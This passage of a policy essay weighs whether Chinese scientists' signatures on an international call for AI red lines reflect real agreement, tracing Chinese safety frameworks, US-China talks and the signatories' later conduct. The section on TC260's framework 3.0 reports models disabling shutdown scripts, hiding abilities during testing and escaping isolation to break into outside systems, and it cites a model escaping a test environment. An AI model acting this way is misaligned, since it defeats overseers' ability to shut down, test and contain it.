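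A defender of the signatures would add that academics matter more in Chinese policymaking than CnAISDA's budget suggests. According to Singer and colleagues, they are often the main channel for policy ideas and advise senior leaders directly. Xue chaired the advisory body behind the ethical norms that the science ministry published in 2021, which call for ensuring that "AI is always under human control". The English translation of a speech Xi gave in July 2026 uses the same words. Such a general phrase could have reached his speech by many routes, so the match is suggestive at most. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's powerful economic planning agency, has also publicly confirmed that CnAISDA has government backing.

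On the symbolic reading, the intended audience is somewhat unclear, since CGTN's launch report named none of the Chinese signatories. The organisers had a clearer motive than Beijing to display the signatures.

Weak influence on government is also a problem outside China. No member of Congress or federal official signed, and Bengio and Hinton may have less influence on the White House than Xue has on the State Council. Dismissing the Chinese signatures for this reason would mean dismissing most of the American ones too.

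One obstacle affects the Chinese side in particular. In March 2025 the US put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. BAAI co-hosted the Beijing dialogue, belongs to CnAISDA and later signed the Call. The listing does not forbid conversation, but Elmgren and his co-authors expect it to discourage technical exchanges about AI, because nobody knows exactly when such an exchange becomes a transfer. This may make it difficult for scientists who agree on red lines to work on them together.

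### Where the readings part

People who think the signatures are symbolic and people who think the agreement is real can both accept that Yao and Zeng fear losing control of AI and that the letter is vague. They disagree about whether the signatories influence the state, whether agreement would survive specific wording, and whether either government would accept verification.

Influence is hard to establish from outside. FAR.AI, the American non-profit that ran the forum behind the Beijing dialogue, reports in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) that the scientists presented their five prohibitions to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm". The announcement does not name the officials or say which proposals they liked. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that the scientists met officials again after the Shanghai dialogue, and that Hinton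 discussed AI safety with some of them privately. These meetings show that the scientists have access to officials. A Chinese rule restricting a dangerous capability would be better evidence of influence, if the government would not have made the rule otherwise.

The Beijing statement is the best evidence that people can still agree when a red line is spelled out in at least one sentence, but regulators would need much more detail. A commenter on the organisers' announcement asked what a ban on self-improvement would mean when AI companies already use AI to write code and help train new models. If the ban covered only fully autonomous improvement, a company could avoid it by having a person approve whatever the system proposed. The Beijing signatories tried to deal with this by requiring human "assistance" as well as approval. They did not say how much assistance is enough, so a Chinese and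 an American regulator could both endorse their sentence and still disagree about most real cases.

The same difficulty appears without any Chinese-American divide. In the report on its workshop about unacceptable risks, The Future Society warned that the specific red lines "do not represent full consensus among participants". The participants had come to discuss red lines and did not have to defend a national interest.

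The signatories have gone furthest beyond their governments on verification. The Beijing statement proposes that countries register their most advanced models and training runs, and that access to global markets depend on an international audit of each country's rules. The Venice statement adds penalties. Three of the same scientists helped present CnAISDA's launch document to an international audience. The part of it that Singer and colleagues reprint does not mention audits or penalties, but asks that the international community stay informed about the most advanced systems and be able to curb dangerous ones. The scientists may have softened their demands to keep official support, or the document may have had a different purpose.

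Another commenter on the announcement objected to the organisers citing the Biological Weapons Convention as a success. The treaty had no verification measures, and the Soviet Union greatly expanded its secret weapons programme after signing it. Some former Soviet biologists later explained that intelligence officers had told them the Americans were probably cheating too. The organisers replied that this was why their letter asks for verification and enforcement, and suggested inspections by an international agency.

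For AI, such an agency would have to inspect companies in both countries, including Z.ai and OpenAI. Yao and Xue have accepted the principle of an international audit, but they cannot commit Beijing to it. Two days after the launch, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the US government totally rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies.

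## What governments and companies have done since

By early December 2026, governments had not concluded the agreement the Call asked for, and there was no public sign that they had begun negotiating one. But the US and China had resumed talks on AI, and Chinese standards officials were writing about loss of control in much more detail than before. These developments are evidence of real agreement about the dangers, but the evidence that anyone in power wants prohibitions is much weaker.

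### Two speeches at the Security Council

Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese vice foreign minister, spoke at the same Security Council session as Kratsios on 24 September 2025. According to Concordia AI, he called for a global consensus on AI governance and for AI to remain under human control at all times. He also urged the major powers to prevent an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons. The next day he backed the UN's new scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and promoted China's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization.

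Ma was clearly closer to the Call than Kratsios was. But in Concordia AI's account, he did not propose banning any AI behaviour or set a deadline. China also gives up little by asking for consensus while the US refuses global governance outright. Ma's speech is weak evidence of real agreement, because it does not show what Beijing would accept if the US were willing to negotiate.

### Chinese policy on loss of control

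China published its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which pairs AI risks with countermeasures, a week before the Call's launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's most powerful internet and AI regulator, guided the work. TC260, a standards committee under the regulator, published the framework with the national computer emergency centre. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) points out that loss of control comes first in the framework's new appendix on trustworthy AI. Under the appendix, developers should build in human control at critical stages so that people keep the final decision. For extreme situations, the framework suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control".

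The framework's recommendations are not binding. Sheehan and Singer expect Chinese officials to turn such guidance into binding standards faster than American officials would. They also think the framework was written mainly for a Chinese audience, partly because the regulator released it at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the UN a week later. This is fairly good evidence that Chinese institutions do not discuss catastrophic risk only to impress foreigners, but it is not evidence that Beijing wants international red lines. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework does not lay the groundwork for any specific international agreement.

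Other Chinese texts from that autumn contain less on the subject. TC260's guidelines for AI emergencies, published the day the Call launched, cover harmful content, data leaks and cyberattacks but not loss of control. In October 2025 China added an article to its Cybersecurity Law promising better AI ethics guidelines and risk monitoring, but Concordia AI found no new obligations for developers in it.

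The best evidence for the symbolic reading came in November 2025 from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. CAICT proposed ranking AI risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave loss of control a "medium-low priority" because it considered the harm very severe but unlikely in the near term. Data leaks from chatbots ranked higher. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, CAICT still wanted long-term monitoring and technical preparation. CAICT has a central role in Chinese AI standards and in companies' safety commitments, so its ranking matters more than an ordinary think tank's would. In 2024, five of the Call's Chinese signatories had asked for prohibitions aimed at loss-of-control risks.

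However, CAICT's ranking depended on an estimate of likelihood, and by September 2026 Chinese officials were describing some of these risks as having already happened. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) refers to reports that some models, when told to shut down, changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. It also refers to reports that other models hid their abilities when they detected that they were being tested, and that some escaped isolation and broke into real outside systems to improve their test scores. According to the preface, AI is showing signs of recursive self-improvement, in which each improvement helps a system make the next one, and its development may outrun human control.

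The Beijing statement or the examples in the Call's FAQ would prohibit several of these behaviours, including unapproved self-improvement, misleading regulators about dangerous abilities and escaping shutdown, whereas TC260 describes them as risks. Its principles require AI to remain under human control at all times and include a commitment to work on common norms for catastrophic risks, which could eventually lead to red lines. But they also make innovation the first priority. The framework also lists as a risk export controls by unnamed countries that cut off supplies of chips and software. This is presumably aimed at the US, which is unlikely to accept that its chip policy is an AI safety problem.

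Framework 3.0 is moderately good evidence that Chinese officials now share much of the signatories' diagnosis, but it does not show that the signatories persuaded them. Officials could have become worried just by following the news. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI had confirmed that one of its models escaped a test environment and reached the AI platform Hugging Face (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*).

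Xi Jinping appealed for human control of AI in July 2026 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. It was his first appearance at the conference, according to AI Safety in China. His attendance may be a better sign of attention than the phrase "human control", which was not new. The speech is weak evidence of real agreement, because a general commitment to human control does not specify what developers should avoid.

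None of this is a prohibition. The two frameworks offer guidance, Xi stated a goal, and CAICT ranked a risk. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) reports that the government is writing more concrete rules for AI agents, meant to keep decision-making authority with users. Those rules might come closer to a prohibition, depending on whether they bind developers and what they forbid.

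Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has proposed a stronger measure that would give the State Council explicit legal power to suspend the development or deployment of AI that could threaten human survival. But he concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree on the need for a comprehensive AI law, and the national legislature does not seem to consider one urgent. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, written about version 2.0, many such academic debates have had limited influence on policy. The nine signatories are mostly academics, so their influence on the government may be limited too.

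### Talks between the US and China

The 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons came out of talks on AI that the US and China held that May. The two countries then held no formal talks on AI risks for two years. When Xi met Donald Trump in South Korea in autumn 2025, he mentioned "good prospects for cooperation" on AI, but the American side did not acknowledge discussing the subject.

The talks resumed after Trump's visit to China in May 2026, when the two presidents agreed to set up an intergovernmental dialogue. China did not say in its announcement what the dialogue would cover. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the aim was to stop powerful models from spreading to non-state actors, which is a narrower concern than loss of control. The Wire China noted unconfirmed American reports that unexpected behaviour by AI systems was also on the summit's agenda.

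Chinese experts who commented at the time were interested but had modest hopes. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* includes comments from two Tsinghua University experts who did not sign the Call. Xiao Qian called a sweeping framework for cooperation unrealistic and recommended narrow projects, such as joint exercises and technical exchanges on safety testing. Sun Chenghao thought a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic, so mutually acceptable red lines would be essential. The idea of red lines therefore has some support in Beijing beyond the signatories, but Sun was thinking of limits on a military use that both countries would continue to develop.

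During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to hold their AI dialogue by November and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House said the two sides had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. But *Urgent* (2026), a report on the agreement by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, calls it "artificial intelligence" throughout.

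The incident channel is moderate evidence that both governments take AI accidents seriously, though it does not restrict what anyone builds. It would also be useful under a future treaty, since countries that verify each other's conduct need a way to report problems.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said he opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi asked for cooperation on safety and for human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A day later Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to what sounds much more like a red line: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

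If China confirms this, it would be the clearest limit on AI that the two governments have agreed on since 2024. So far only the American side has described the agreement, and Bessent did not define "major", so a drone that chose its own targets in a small skirmish might not break the rule. The agreement also concerns military uses, which the five Chinese scientists left out of their Beijing red lines. It does not cover systems that copy themselves or deceive their developers. It shows that the governments can agree on a limit when both see an interest in it, but it is weak evidence that they agree with the signatories.

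The two governments still distrust each other. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also reports that Bessent said in the interview that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Earlier that week, the US Commerce Department had moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips.

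### Statements by other governments and the missed deadline

Other governments went further in public. On 22 September, Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission wanted mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) cites AI systems that had recently circumvented testing safeguards. On 24 September, civil-society groups counted more than 27 heads of state and government behind the statement.

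China does not appear to have joined the statement. Its support would have been the most important news, so a headline about the Dutch government would have been very unlikely if Xi had been among the leaders. This inference from press coverage is less certain than a check of the full list.

In November, governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents, according to *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026). Neither the US nor China signed, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The text sets no deadlines or common risk limits, so signing it would have required very little of Beijing.

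China's absence from the Paris text slightly favours the symbolic reading, but China may have stayed out because the text came from a small group led by France. Chinese diplomats prefer to work through the UN, where developing countries have a vote. A proposal for binding limits at the UN would test Beijing's intentions much better, but nobody seems to have made one.

UN officials were still asking governments to act. On 7 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for international red lines and asked, "where is the action?" Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year. A framework that met this target could still arrive almost eleven months after the Call's deadline. The next day, he told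 the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier AI and repeated his call to launch negotiations on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

The Call's deadline will therefore almost certainly pass without an agreement. Trump and Xi are due to meet once more before then, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but Reuters named tariffs as the unfinished business for that meeting. Even the organisers' more modest aim of opening treaty talks by the deadline looks out of reach.

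The missed deadline is a poor test of whether the Chinese signatories were sincere. Their government repeatedly asked for international cooperation on AI, while the American president publicly rejected global rules. But because the United States refused, Beijing also did not have to choose between binding limits and its AI industry.

### What the signatories and their institutions did

Z.ai is the only Chinese AI company that signed the Call, so its conduct is the most direct test of whether signing changes what a company does. In September 2026 AI Safety in China reported that Z.ai was releasing its GLM-5.3 model in stages. In a staged release, developers usually give a new model to a limited group first and look for dangerous uses before they release it more widely. This precaution is especially useful for Z.ai because it lets people download its models and cannot take back the copies.

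Z.ai's staged release is modest evidence of real agreement with the Call. It affected a product, but staging only delays full release, and a company may have commercial reasons for delay. Chinese companies that had not signed the Call were also taking precautions. In October the same newsletter reported that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot's model, Kimi, had curbs on cyber offence. This makes it less likely that signing the Call explains Z.ai's staged release.

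Anthropic is a reasonable Western comparison because several of its employees signed the Call but the company did not. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" that would require cooperation with China. This went much further than a staged release, but it depended on competitors agreeing, while Z.ai acted alone. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, as saying China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. That may be true of the government, but it does not show what Chinese scientists would think of a pause they had helped to design.

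Another Chinese signatory, Yi Zeng, co-led a report for the World Internet Conference in November 2025 with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University. It proposed joint restrictions on AI in areas related to weapons of mass destruction, and emergency procedures that would let countries suspend risky experiments and stop a model's deployment. These proposals are more concrete than anything in the Call. The Cyberspace Administration of China organises the conference, so Zeng had a good chance of reaching the regulator, but AI Safety in China found no mention of AI safety in the official accounts of the opening and plenary sessions.

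Brian Tse's Concordia AI tests AI models for dangerous abilities and publishes the results. It reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated, and in August that its risk indices had risen severalfold. That summer, Xue Lan discussed AI safety with Yoshua Bengio and others at a Concordia AI forum in Shanghai, whose topics included recursive self-improvement. This work is good evidence that several signatories care about the problem, though most of them had worked on it before the Call and would probably have continued without it.

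### A later appeal without Chinese signatures

On 24 September 2026 two of the Call's organisers, CeSIA and The Future Society, published the *Statement on RSI 2026* with AI Safety Connect, a group that holds events on AI safety. The three groups ask governments to limit recursive self-improvement until developers can do it safely, and to open negotiations on international thresholds. They also call for an independent authority that can enforce rules, and for outside auditors who can publish their findings freely.

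None of the nine Chinese signatories of the Call was on the statement's list on 28 September, and neither was any institution from mainland China. Their absence is not good evidence that they had lost interest or that Beijing had discouraged them, because the list was only four days old and had just 22 organisations and 9 individuals. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, whose concern about AI is not in doubt, were not on it either.

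The statement also asks governments to join the leaders' coalition that China had apparently stayed out of, so signing it may be awkward for a dean at a Chinese state university. Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang had signed the London declaration a few months earlier, so at least two of the nine were still willing to sign international warnings in 2026.
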